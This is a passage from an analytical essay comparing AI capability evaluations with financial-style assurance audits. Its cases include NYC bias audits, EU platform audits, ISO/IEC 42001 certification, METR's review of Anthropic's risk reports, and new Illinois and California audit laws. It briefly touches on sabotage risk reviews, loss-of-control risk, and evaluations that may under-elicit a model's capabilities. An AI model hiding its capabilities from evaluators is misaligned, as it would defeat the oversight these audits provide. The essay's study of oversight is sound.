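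Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data reliability and demographic coverage among the difficulties with the law. Their firm sells software for complying with the law, so they have an interest in better rules but not in exaggerating how hard compliance is.

### Passing a test that has no pass mark

An employer complies once it has had a recent bias audit, published the summary and given the required notices. The auditor doesn't have to reach a conclusion and, according to Lam and colleagues, the tool doesn't have to pass.

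Some auditors and vendors have added their own conclusions. One auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' study declared that tools had "passed" various standards, sometimes without demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. Another report, based entirely on test data, showed all green lights on a dashboard that could also show yellow or red. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", which impact ratios cannot establish.

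Unlike assurance practitioners, bias auditors have no common wording for their conclusions and no agreed professional standard for how much work they must do before writing "passed". An employer could ask three auditors what evidence they would require and hire the one who required the least. Accountants call this opinion shopping, and Lam and colleagues warn that it makes voluntarily adopting strict independence rules a business risk for any audit firm.

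A legal minimum for impact ratios would at least define what it means to pass. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), who studied employers' responses to the law in *Null Compliance*, think even an arbitrary minimum would be an improvement. But a minimum would also give employers a reason to raise their ratios without fixing their software. An employer at 0.75 could try different time periods and definitions of "selected" until one of them produced 0.81. A minimum would therefore work only if the auditor also had to examine those choices.

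### What employers publish, and who pays

A first violation of the law costs an employer up to $500, and later ones cost $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year (365 × $1,500). The law has no separate penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

A rejected applicant can still sue the employer under other discrimination laws, but would probably have no claim against the auditor. New York's courts generally follow the near-privity rule, which requires a relationship with the auditor that is close to a contractual one, and an applicant is one of thousands of strangers who might visit the website. The applicant would also have to show that they found the audit and relied on it.

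Audit reports are difficult to find. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of companies that mostly had hired Cornell University graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students had up to 30 minutes for each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to correct any mistakes. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

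The other 253 may not have used such software, or may have decided that it didn't carry enough weight in their decisions to be covered, so they didn't necessarily break the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Because employers make that judgement privately, an outsider can't tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Because of it, they could count the employers that had complied but not those that hadn't.

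Nearly all the published results were favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the audit industry told interviewers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the results. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers are hiding bad results, but employers have an incentive to do so. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

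Gerchick and colleagues, who had another year of reports, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. The two findings may well be compatible, because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. Both sets of figures describe the software that employers were willing to write about, which may be better than the rest of what they use.

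### Enforcement up to 2026

The city could find hidden or faulty audits by looking for them, but it mostly waited for complaints. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". State auditors called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring software, and 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department.

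The department had found one problem in the bias audits that 32 companies had posted. When the state Comptroller's staff rechecked those audits, they found at least 17 potential problems. Department staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The Comptroller's review was much closer to an accountant's idea of an audit than the bias audits were, because the Comptroller's staff tested the department's work themselves and stated a conclusion about it.

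The department accepted most of the recommendations. DLA Piper lists better handling of complaints, staff training, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software. The firm advises employers to expect more investigations and not to assume that a vendor's audit satisfies the law.

New York City's law was still in force in August 2026, when two lawyers, Cunningham and Witt (2026), reviewed state and local rules on AI in employment. It requires employers to measure a disparity and publish it, but other laws determine whether the disparity is illegal. Illinois's Human Rights Act, by contrast, has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI by employers since January 2026 and has required them to tell people about certain uses.

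### A bias audit built on explicit criteria

Lam and colleagues describe a more demanding version, the "criterion audit". An independent auditor decides whether a system meets a published list of requirements derived from a law or similar standard, and publishes at least part of the result. They also want auditors to have standard training and accreditation, which the field doesn't yet provide. They work for BABL AI, which has used this method for audits under the city's law since 2022, so they are describing their employer's product as well as proposing a standard.

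The work can follow two approaches, based loosely on accountants' direct and attestation engagements. Lam and colleagues prefer the one modelled on attestation, because auditors who test a system themselves may struggle to judge their own testing impartially. The auditor first finds out how the system works, then reviews the company's documents and forms an initial view. The auditor then checks that the evidence is genuine, for example by examining official communication logs or watching the company's staff repeat a calculation. The published report shows whether the company met each criterion and gives an overall result and a formal opinion.

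For the city's law, they wrote 14 main criteria in three groups.

| Group | Criteria | Example of what the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of impact ratios | 8 | Why its definition of a successful outcome, such as an interview or a job offer, is appropriate |
| Governance | 3 | That whoever is accountable for bias can influence changes to the product |
| Risk assessment | 3 | That it considered the risks from the point of view of several groups of people the tool affects |

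The first group deals with many of the weaknesses in the city's own rules. The company has to explain why its data is suitable, disclose the settings it used and show how uncertain each ratio is. It must also test whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant, so the employer with 500 male and 400 female applicants couldn't dismiss its 10-point gap as chance.

A system with a ratio below 0.8 could still pass, because the criteria require a justification for the group's disadvantage but don't specify what makes a justification good enough. Suppose the employer replies that fewer women had a forklift licence. One auditor might accept that, while another might ask for proof that the job involves driving a forklift. The criteria also require risks to be assessed "in a sufficiently rigorous manner", a phrase about as open to interpretation as "significantly help" in Anthropic's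 threshold for weapons. Explicit criteria are an improvement mainly because readers can see where the auditor had to use judgement.

The governance and risk criteria go beyond the city's law, which doesn't mention either subject. Lam and colleagues argue that an auditor can't trust a company's ratios without knowing how carefully it produced them. This seems right, and it resembles a financial auditor's interest in internal controls. But an employer could comply with the law without meeting these criteria, so a "fail" from BABL AI wouldn't necessarily mean the employer had broken it. And as long as a simpler audit satisfies the city, only employers who care about quality have a reason to pay for this one.

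### Comparison with capability evaluations

Bias tests have clearly better evidence than dangerous-capability evaluations. Historical data records decisions the software has already made about real people, so the auditor doesn't have to work out what the software might do with better tools, and the software can't have behaved differently because of the audit. Outsiders can also check the arithmetic. Gerchick and colleagues found reports in which a selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and people selected in the same table. Outsiders couldn't catch a similar error in a model's score on private hacking tasks.

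New York City has a fairly precise formula for measuring bias but sets no limit on the result. AI developers do set thresholds, which trigger serious consequences, but they have no precise way to measure whether a model has reached them. Readers of either kind of report therefore have to decide for themselves whether an impact ratio of 0.75 or a score of 18 out of 40 is acceptable.

The organisation being examined has similar control over the work. It usually chooses the evaluator and supplies the data or the access, and it can often keep an unwelcome result to itself. Withholding a result may be illegal in New York, but the city has rarely checked for compliance and the law has made little difference.

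These faults would be easier to fix in bias testing. An employer could already ask a practitioner for reasonable assurance that its published ratios include every applicant and follow the city's formula. The two would first have to agree in writing which group to use for comparison and how to treat people who didn't state their race or sex, and the employer would have to give the practitioner access to its hiring records. An AI developer that wanted the same assurance that its model was below a weapons threshold would also need a way to show that nobody could elicit more capability from the model than the evaluators had.

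## AI engagements designed as audits

Some AI engagements deliberately follow the assurance model. In these, auditors check a company's claims about its systems, or whether the company has followed the law and its own rules. They are rarely asked to discover what a model can do.

The largest group of examples comes from the European Union, where the audits cover social networks, search engines and online shops rather than AI developers. These audits are relevant to AI because the auditors must examine recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products each user sees.

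### The yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Each year they must also assess "systemic risks", such as harm to children or to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Under Article 37, each company must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check its compliance.

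The detailed rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), have much in common with financial auditing. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, which the Commission describes as a "high, but not absolute, level of confidence" that the audit has missed no misstatement. Before choosing any procedures, the auditor estimates inherent, control and detection risk separately for each duty. The conclusion on each duty must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

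The platform must give the auditor documents before the work starts, answer later requests without undue delay, and provide access to its algorithms and testing environments. It may not influence the choice of procedures, so the work can't be reduced to an agreed-upon procedures engagement. If the platform can't find one firm with all the necessary skills, it can hire several, and auditors can subcontract work to specialists.

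The independence rules are stricter than any that apply to AI evaluators today. The Commission tells platforms to watch for auditors who have also sold them other services, such as one-off tests of content moderation for the platform's internal use. Under a similar rule for AI, an organisation that had run biology tests for a developer's internal use might be unable to audit that developer. Few organisations can run such tests, so the rule could leave some developers short of auditors.

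Most audit firms do the work under ISAE 3000. Companies published the first round of reports at the end of 2024, and the accountancy firm KPMG found that 17 of them used the standard. The reports on X and on Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, did not. X then changed auditors, and the new firm, BDO (2025), followed ISAE 3000 and planned its work to obtain reasonable assurance.

The audit of the Google Play app store, which Google (2025) published, is an example of attestation. Google's managers first report on the store's compliance, listing the act's provisions and their own verdict on each. The accountants' assurance report follows, so Google has measured its own compliance and committed itself in writing before the accountants give their conclusion.

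### Good marks on vague criteria

KPMG (2026) found that 79 per cent of opinions were positive in the second round, up from 72 per cent in the first, while negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent. KPMG also found that, in the first round, only Wikimedia's report contained no negative conclusions.

Even when negative conclusions are rare, most platforms can end up with a negative overall opinion, because a single one is enough. Suppose an auditor reaches 30 conclusions about a platform, and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of being negative. The chance of at least one negative is

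1 − 0.94³⁰ ≈ 0.84

or 84 per cent. The overall opinion therefore says little about how well a platform complies, and readers have to look at the conclusions on the duties they care about.

Even those conclusions depend on criteria that leave much to the auditor's judgement, such as the duty to explain a recommender system's "main parameters". Suppose a video platform ranks clips using 300 signals, five of which account for 60 per cent of the ranking. One auditor might accept an explanation that named those five, while another might insist on the 40 signals that account for 95 per cent.

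Auditors have mostly left this problem to the companies. The assurance report published by Zalando, a German fashion retailer, makes the company responsible for interpreting requirements that have "varying interpretations" and for developing benchmarks where it needs them. The Commission similarly tells auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the platform uses. For example, if the act requires a platform to handle complaints in a "timely" way, the platform might set itself a limit of 30 days. If the platform keeps to that limit but the auditor thinks two weeks would be more reasonable, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive with comments".

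Critics think this lets auditors avoid the hardest part of the job. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks meaningfully, especially those from recommender systems. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, argues that without clear standards, an audit's effectiveness depends on which firm does it and how that firm defines the key terms.

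An accountant could fairly defend the auditors' method by pointing out that in attestation the company is supposed to do the measuring, and that the accountancy body ICAEW advises writing down the company's benchmarks when a law is vague. But the Commission explicitly lets auditors comment on a platform's benchmarks, and readers would learn more about recommender systems if they did so boldly.

An auditor that criticises its client may lose the client, though. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave more critical opinions than its peers, including unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was already investigating. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X hired BDO instead of working on FTI's recommendations. This doesn't show that BDO was lenient. But FTI's critical audit was the one that didn't use ISAE 3000, so knowing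 which standard an audit used tells us little about how critical it was.

The DSA audits have clearly defined parties, reasonable assurance, wide access for the auditor and a fixed form of conclusion. Their main weaknesses are their criteria and the audited company's freedom to choose and replace its auditor.

### Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001

An AI company can also have its management system certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023 that sets requirements for the policies, roles and procedures governing how an organisation develops or uses AI. The company must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, run internal audits and correct the faults it finds. It must also list which of the standard's suggested controls it uses and justify leaving out the rest.

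A certification body first reads the company's documents. Its auditors then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. If the auditors are satisfied, the body issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

Suppose a developer's procedures require a hacking test before every release, and a senior manager's approval if the model solves 20 or more of the 40 tasks. The auditor picks three releases and finds test records for all of them. One model solved 18 tasks, one 22 and one 31, and a manager approved the last two. The auditor concludes that the company followed its procedures. The auditor's job doesn't include judging whether 20 was a sensible limit, or whether better tools would have raised the 18 to 25, so the certificate doesn't cover what the models can do.

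Anthropic announced a certificate under this standard in January 2025. A hospital can learn from the certificate that outsiders found the covered procedures met the standard, but not whether the latest Claude model could break into a hospital network. The hospital should also read the certificate's scope, because a company can certify only one product or one part of its business.

Certification meets several requirements that capability evaluations don't. The criteria are public and come from a recognised body, and the certifier commits to a verdict. National accreditation bodies also check many certifiers, and since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out the competence certifiers need for AI. No such system exists for the organisations that test frontier models. But the certificate states no level of assurance, and it is usually all that outsiders see, because the company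 keeps the detailed audit report.

The work can still help someone learn about a model. Good evidence that the developer reviews its test records and investigates odd results gives an evaluator reason to set control risk below 100 per cent.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Attestation needs a statement for the practitioner to examine, and a capability evaluation usually starts without one. Anthropic does make such statements in its risk reports, where it argues that its models pose a particular level of risk and lists its evidence. METR has reviewed several of these reports, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of the report for that review (METR, 2026).

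The next one, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), best shows how such a review works. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was "very low". The model scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so they no longer revealed much, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

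METR found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the published result would have looked equally reassuring whether all 16 employees put the chance at 1 per cent or at 40 per cent. The survey's title and wording also suggested which answer Anthropic expected. Anthropic followed up with the five employees who at first chose a higher answer, to clarify what they had meant, but not with those whose answers implied less risk.

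Anthropic then wrote that none of the five participants believed the model had met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of them had never directly answered the question. An accountant would call Anthropic's sentence a misstatement, and METR could find it only because it had asked for the details behind the summary.

METR rated five of Anthropic's claims. The table gives its ratings for four of them, on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the sentence about the survey.

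| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would still be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Yes |

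METR was uncertain about the second claim because AI could speed up research greatly without automating all of it. If models ran every experiment and people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because of the results of its own evaluations and because there were no credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science in the months since its release.

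Nobody knew the second fact in February 2026, when Anthropic made the claim. METR's review therefore supports the claim, but not the idea that Anthropic had good enough grounds for making it at the time. Readers deciding whether to trust the company's next risk report should probably care more about the grounds.

### How close the reviews come to attestation

The parties' roles fit the attestation model well. Anthropic is responsible for the AI model, measures it and makes the claim, while METR decides whether the claim holds up. METR also used its own evidence, as a practitioner must, in addition to looking for gaps in Anthropic's argument. Its measurements of how long a software task Claude models can complete were one piece of evidence among several, whereas in an ordinary capability evaluation they would be the final product.

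The severity scale partly serves the same purpose as materiality in an audit. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion, and "critical" if it is serious enough for METR to disagree with that conclusion. METR found no critical issues, but said it might have if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had been unable to supply more.

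METR told readers more about corrections than a financial auditor would. An auditor who finds an error in draft accounts asks the managers to correct it and, if they do, normally gives a clean opinion, so shareholders rarely hear about the error. METR published one review of the risk report as it first received it and another that assumed the corrections had been made, with a list of the differences. It recommends that readers use the first review (METR 2026).

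The review also fails to meet other requirements of an audit. Two reviewers might apply the criterion "very low" differently, and METR doesn't state a level of assurance. METR saw only summaries of some of the evidence, including the follow-up conversations with employees. The review covered a single section of the risk report, so it provides no assurance about chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though METR wants companies to be able only to make redactions in future.

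### Anthropic's policy and its proposal for a law

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Otherwise, the company can skip the review unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

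When a review takes place, the reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether its redactions are reasonable, and identifies any claims they dispute. Anthropic says it won't choose teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. About once a year, it also commissions a separate review of whether it kept to the policy's main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it is similar to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit with Anthropic's policy as the criteria.

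In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law that would go further than its own policy. At least every six months, large developers would publish a risk report on biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. They would also have to regularly engage at least one qualified outside evaluator, no matter how little of the report they had redacted. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the most capable models, question the developer and publish a review.

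Two details of Anthropic's proposal would bring it close to an attestation engagement. Each developer would certify every year that it had complied with its own safety framework, which would give the evaluator a formal statement to compare with the evidence. The developer could face civil penalties for a material misrepresentation. Anthropic also proposes a test for redactions that an evaluator could apply. A reader of the public report should be able to reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to that of someone with all the developer's information.

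The evaluator would also have to examine the models and form its own view of the risks, so the proposal combines attestation with direct work. The proposal does not define an acceptable level of risk. Anthropic concedes that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and suggests government or pooled funding to help create one.

The proposal also addresses "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. Government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and highly rated ones could be assigned to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Under random assignment, a platform in X's position could not have picked its next auditor. Anthropic has an interest in such a law, which would probably disrupt its rivals more because Anthropic already publishes risk reports and lets outsiders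 review parts of them. But random assignment would also end Anthropic's current freedom to choose its reviewers.

### Illinois: an assessment and an audit

In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train the largest models. The Illinois General Assembly treated outside assessment and auditing as different things. From 2028, each developer must publish a safety framework that includes its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". Capability evaluations are a form of this assessment. The act doesn't set a minimum amount of outside assessment, but when a developer releases a new model, it must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

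The act requires the audit in a separate subsection. Every year, starting in 2028, the developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, disclosure and honest statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

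Because the developer must comply with its own framework, the framework becomes part of the audit criteria. If the developer commits in its framework to testing whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, the auditor must check whether it ran the test. A developer with lenient thresholds could pass easily, just as a platform with lenient benchmarks can under the DSA.

However, the audit may cover more than procedures. The same section of the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. On a plain reading, an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section must consider whether the developer's published claims about risk were misleading. That would require something like METR's work on the survey of 16 employees.

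The auditor has to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" to mean the rules for auditing financial statements, which don't fit an AI developer's safety framework. Their attestation standards would fit much better, and an auditor could perhaps justify using them as "best practices".

Under another clause, the auditor is entitled to all reasonably necessary materials, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict taking notes, copying and keeping documents. These restrictions could make it hard to keep the working papers that assurance standards require. An auditor who can't copy the record of a hacking test would need a very good description of it, or an agreement that the developer will preserve the original.

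### California: a registered auditor and a voluntary scheme

California's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but whether an audit is required depends on other laws. The bill's text on CalMatters defines a "covered AI audit" as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" an AI system needs to comply with state law. Unregistered auditors may not offer or sell these audits.

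This definition describes an audit of a company's arrangements. It would probably cover an outsider's check on whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its published framework, as California law requires, but probably not an outsider's running 40 hacking tasks on a model and publishing the score.

AB 1405 also specifies the content of the audit report in more detail than most AI evaluators' own rules do. The auditor must state the scope, the results and the basis for them, and disclose anything within the scope that was not assessed and any material gaps in evidence or access. For example, an evaluator who had ten days with a model and never saw its unedited reasoning would have to disclose both limits in the report.

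The independence rules bar auditors from evaluating their own work, so an organisation that designed a developer's tests could not audit them. Auditors also may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the developer in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, which could conflict with the limits on copying that Illinois allows.

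Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's rules, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Those standards cover both examinations, which give reasonable assurance, and agreed-upon procedures, which give none. It is unclear which of them AB 1405 requires for a covered audit, so readers would still need to check which one the accountant carried out.

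The companion law, SB 813, covers the independent verification organisations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework. A more ambitious version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026, would have created a state commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and "advanced" standards for safety. Auditors could have assessed a model against these standards.

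Legislators dropped both the commission and its standards. Under the enacted text on CalMatters, a state agency has until 2028 to write criteria for choosing auditors, including their independence and expertise in assessing risk. The agency must align these criteria with existing assurance standards where practicable. Applicants must propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use. California will therefore vet the auditors without defining a safe model, and the criteria for judging models will have to come from the auditors or from existing standards.

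Neither of the two laws requires a developer to have an audit, and SB 813 says so explicitly. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) nevertheless calls them California's "new audit requirements".

No general federal law covers the subject yet. The bill that would license verification organisations is a discussion draft and a Massachusetts provision is pending, so neither places any duty on developers today. Anthropic's June framework is one company's proposal. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, also covers executive actions and other industry proposals. It warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are still "notoriously difficult" to construct.

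### Model tests as evidence inside an audit

These engagements have different origins, but their designers gave similar answers to the question of what an auditor should conclude on.

| Engagement | What the conclusion is about | Criteria | Level of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audit | A platform's compliance with each duty | The act, as the platform's benchmarks interpret it | Reasonable |
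| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | A company's procedures for AI | The standard | None stated |
| METR's review of a risk report | Anthropic's claims about risk | Anthropic's phrase "very low" | None stated |
| Illinois audit | A developer's compliance with the act and its own framework | The act and the framework | None stated |
| California covered audit | Controls that a state law makes necessary | The law concerned | Depends on the engagement |

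In every row, the subject of the audit is a claim, a duty or a set of controls. The auditor can use a system's test score as evidence for a conclusion about that subject, but not as the conclusion itself.

This arrangement is useful because few accountants could run a serious hacking test and most AI evaluators lack an accountancy firm's quality rules. ISAE 3000 lets a practitioner use an expert's work after checking that the expert is competent and objective and that the work is adequate for the purpose. The practitioner remains solely responsible for the conclusion. Illinois asks for a similar combination, since its auditors must have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety.

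Suppose a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model can solve 20 of 40 hacking tasks. The developer reports that its model solved 18, which is below the threshold, and releases it. An auditor confirms that the threshold of 20 was in force, that the developer used the right tasks and that the raw records show 18 successes. An audit of the developer's controls could end there with a clean conclusion.

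The auditor then asks an outside evaluator to test the model with better tools, and the model solves 23 tasks. The controls worked as the developer had described, and the score of 18 was an accurate record of the earlier test. But the statement that the model was below the threshold is wrong, and checking the paperwork would not have revealed the error. An auditor therefore needs an evaluator to give a conclusion on what the model can do, but may not need one to give a conclusion only on controls.

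If the evaluator had also scored 18, the auditor would have a harder decision. Two scores below 20 are stronger evidence than one, but they do not rule out that an attacker with other tools could reach 20. The auditor could give a separate conclusion on each claim, as DSA auditors do for each duty. The developer might then receive reasonable assurance that it followed its framework and reported its scores correctly, and a disclaimer on whether the model's full ability is below the threshold.

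## Choosing between "audit", "evaluation" and "red-teaming"

Most capability evaluations don't meet the assurance profession's requirements for an audit. But some of the researchers who have studied AI auditing most closely use the term much more broadly.

### Audits as a way to hold companies to account

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as any independent assessment that compares a particular system with "articulated expectations" for the purpose of accountability. The assessors can work for the company that built the system if they are separate enough from its engineers. The expectations can be as vague as a list of ethical principles or as precise as the four-fifths rule for hiring. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) similarly defines an audit as any process in which someone evaluates an AI system against specific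 criteria and gives the findings to the company, the public or a body such as a regulator. Neither definition includes a level of assurance or a signed opinion.

The broad meaning has the advantage of including work that has made a difference. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. NIST began measuring this only after outside researchers published Gender Shades, a study of commercial face-analysis software. NIST then found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be mistakenly matched. The Gender Shades researchers gave no assurance conclusion, but they exposed a problem that an auditor could easily have missed while giving NIST's procedures a clean opinion.

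A definition based on purpose is hard for readers to apply, though. Suppose two teams give a model the same 40 hacking tasks and use the same pass mark. One team wants to persuade the developer to delay a release, and the other wants to publish a journal article. Only the first team has done an audit in Birhane and colleagues' sense, but a reader who sees "18 out of 40" can't tell which team wrote the report. An audit may also fail to achieve its purpose. Birhane and colleagues found that only some AI audits led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Only 14 per cent of academic audits of particular products, models or algorithms used the word "accountability" in their abstracts.

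Researchers who favour a broad meaning of "audit" also disagree about the types of audit, even across three papers that share an author, Raji. If a platform hires an accountancy firm for its yearly audit under EU law, that is a second-party audit by Costanza-Chock and colleagues' definitions, a third-party audit by Raji and colleagues' and an internal audit by Birhane and colleagues'. If journalists test the platform without its help, Costanza-Chock and colleagues would call this a third-party audit and Birhane and colleagues an external one, while Raji and colleagues note that people don't conventionally call such work an audit. Readers therefore can't tell from a phrase like "third-party audit" on a report's cover whether the company paid for the work.

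### How much support ISO's definition gives

Supporters of the broad meaning can also point to ISO, whose definition lets organisations audit themselves against their own policies or work instructions. The definition is used well outside computing too. *Audit*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, takes a nearly identical one from an ISO standard on managing physical assets.

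ISO is broad about who can audit but stricter about what an audit involves. Under its definition, audit findings show whether something conforms to the audit criteria. Its principles are meant to enable auditors working separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. A developer's staff could therefore do an internal audit of whether their colleagues had run every test the company committed to in its safety framework. If they only reported the model's score on 40 hacking tasks, ISO would call that testing.

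### Does the word bring access and authority?

A more practical argument for the broad meaning is that it might help outsiders get the access they need to test AI systems. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. All of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information, such as a right to enter a facility and inspect its records. Outside testers of AI systems usually have no such right. One journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the law was probably the biggest barrier, because collecting data in breach of a website's terms might violate an American anti-hacking statute. Legislators may be more willing to protect "auditors" than people who call themselves critics or researchers.

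But access comes from a law or a contract, and calling work an audit guarantees neither. New York City requires "bias audits" but leaves auditors to arrange their own access to the software, while the EU's audit rules oblige platforms to open their algorithms. Outsiders can also succeed without calling their work an audit. Foxglove, a non-profit legal group, uses legal challenges, campaigns and petitions, and Birhane and colleagues credit it with the reversal of an algorithm that graded British school-leavers. They also mention work that led to major structural change though nobody had labelled it an audit.

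Putting the word "audit" into law can exclude some people from the work. In 2029, California will stop unregistered auditors from selling certain audits. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, worried in an interview with Costanza-Chock and colleagues that laws would define audits too narrowly. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran another AI audit firm, worried that if the law required audits without defining them, "disingenuous businesses" would rush in to supply them. In the researchers' survey of 152 people in and around the field, 47 per cent favoured an explicit legal definition and 53 per cent preferred standards and guidelines.

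### Audit-washing

Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, think mandatory audits will not make companies and public agencies answer for the harm their algorithms cause until the word "audit" has a clear meaning and audit standards are adequate and well understood. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes *audit-washing*, by analogy with greenwashing, as the use of audits by powerful interests to give an impression of accountability without the substance.

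Two companies that sell hiring software have been criticized for how they presented reviews of their products. ORCAA audited HireVue. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of making people accept a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. The other company, pymetrics, hired academics who examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published their methods. It then marketed the work as a "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Other researchers protested in an open letter.

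These cases don't show that a narrower use of "audit" would solve the problem. Critics of pymetrics objected mainly to the words "third-party", and HireVue could have misrepresented an "evaluation" just as easily. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, made a misleading claim without the word "audit". It claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union, which didn't address the legal actions over how it had collected people's photographs. A narrow definition of "audit" prevents companies from using the reputation of accountants this way, but Clearview was using the reputation of a civil rights group.

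Farley and Lansang (2025) go further and want governments to require AI audits by professional auditors who follow established standards under official oversight. This would remove much of the ambiguity, but it would reserve the word "audit" for a profession that hardly exists yet for frontier models. The proposal therefore makes more sense as a goal than as a rule for labelling this year's reports.

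### Power's critique and the expectation gap

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting scholar Michael Power asked why auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He traced the spread to political demands for accountability and control, and argued that people expected more of audits than audits could deliver. An audit can work as a ritual if it reassures people because somebody has checked, whether or not the check could have found what worried them.

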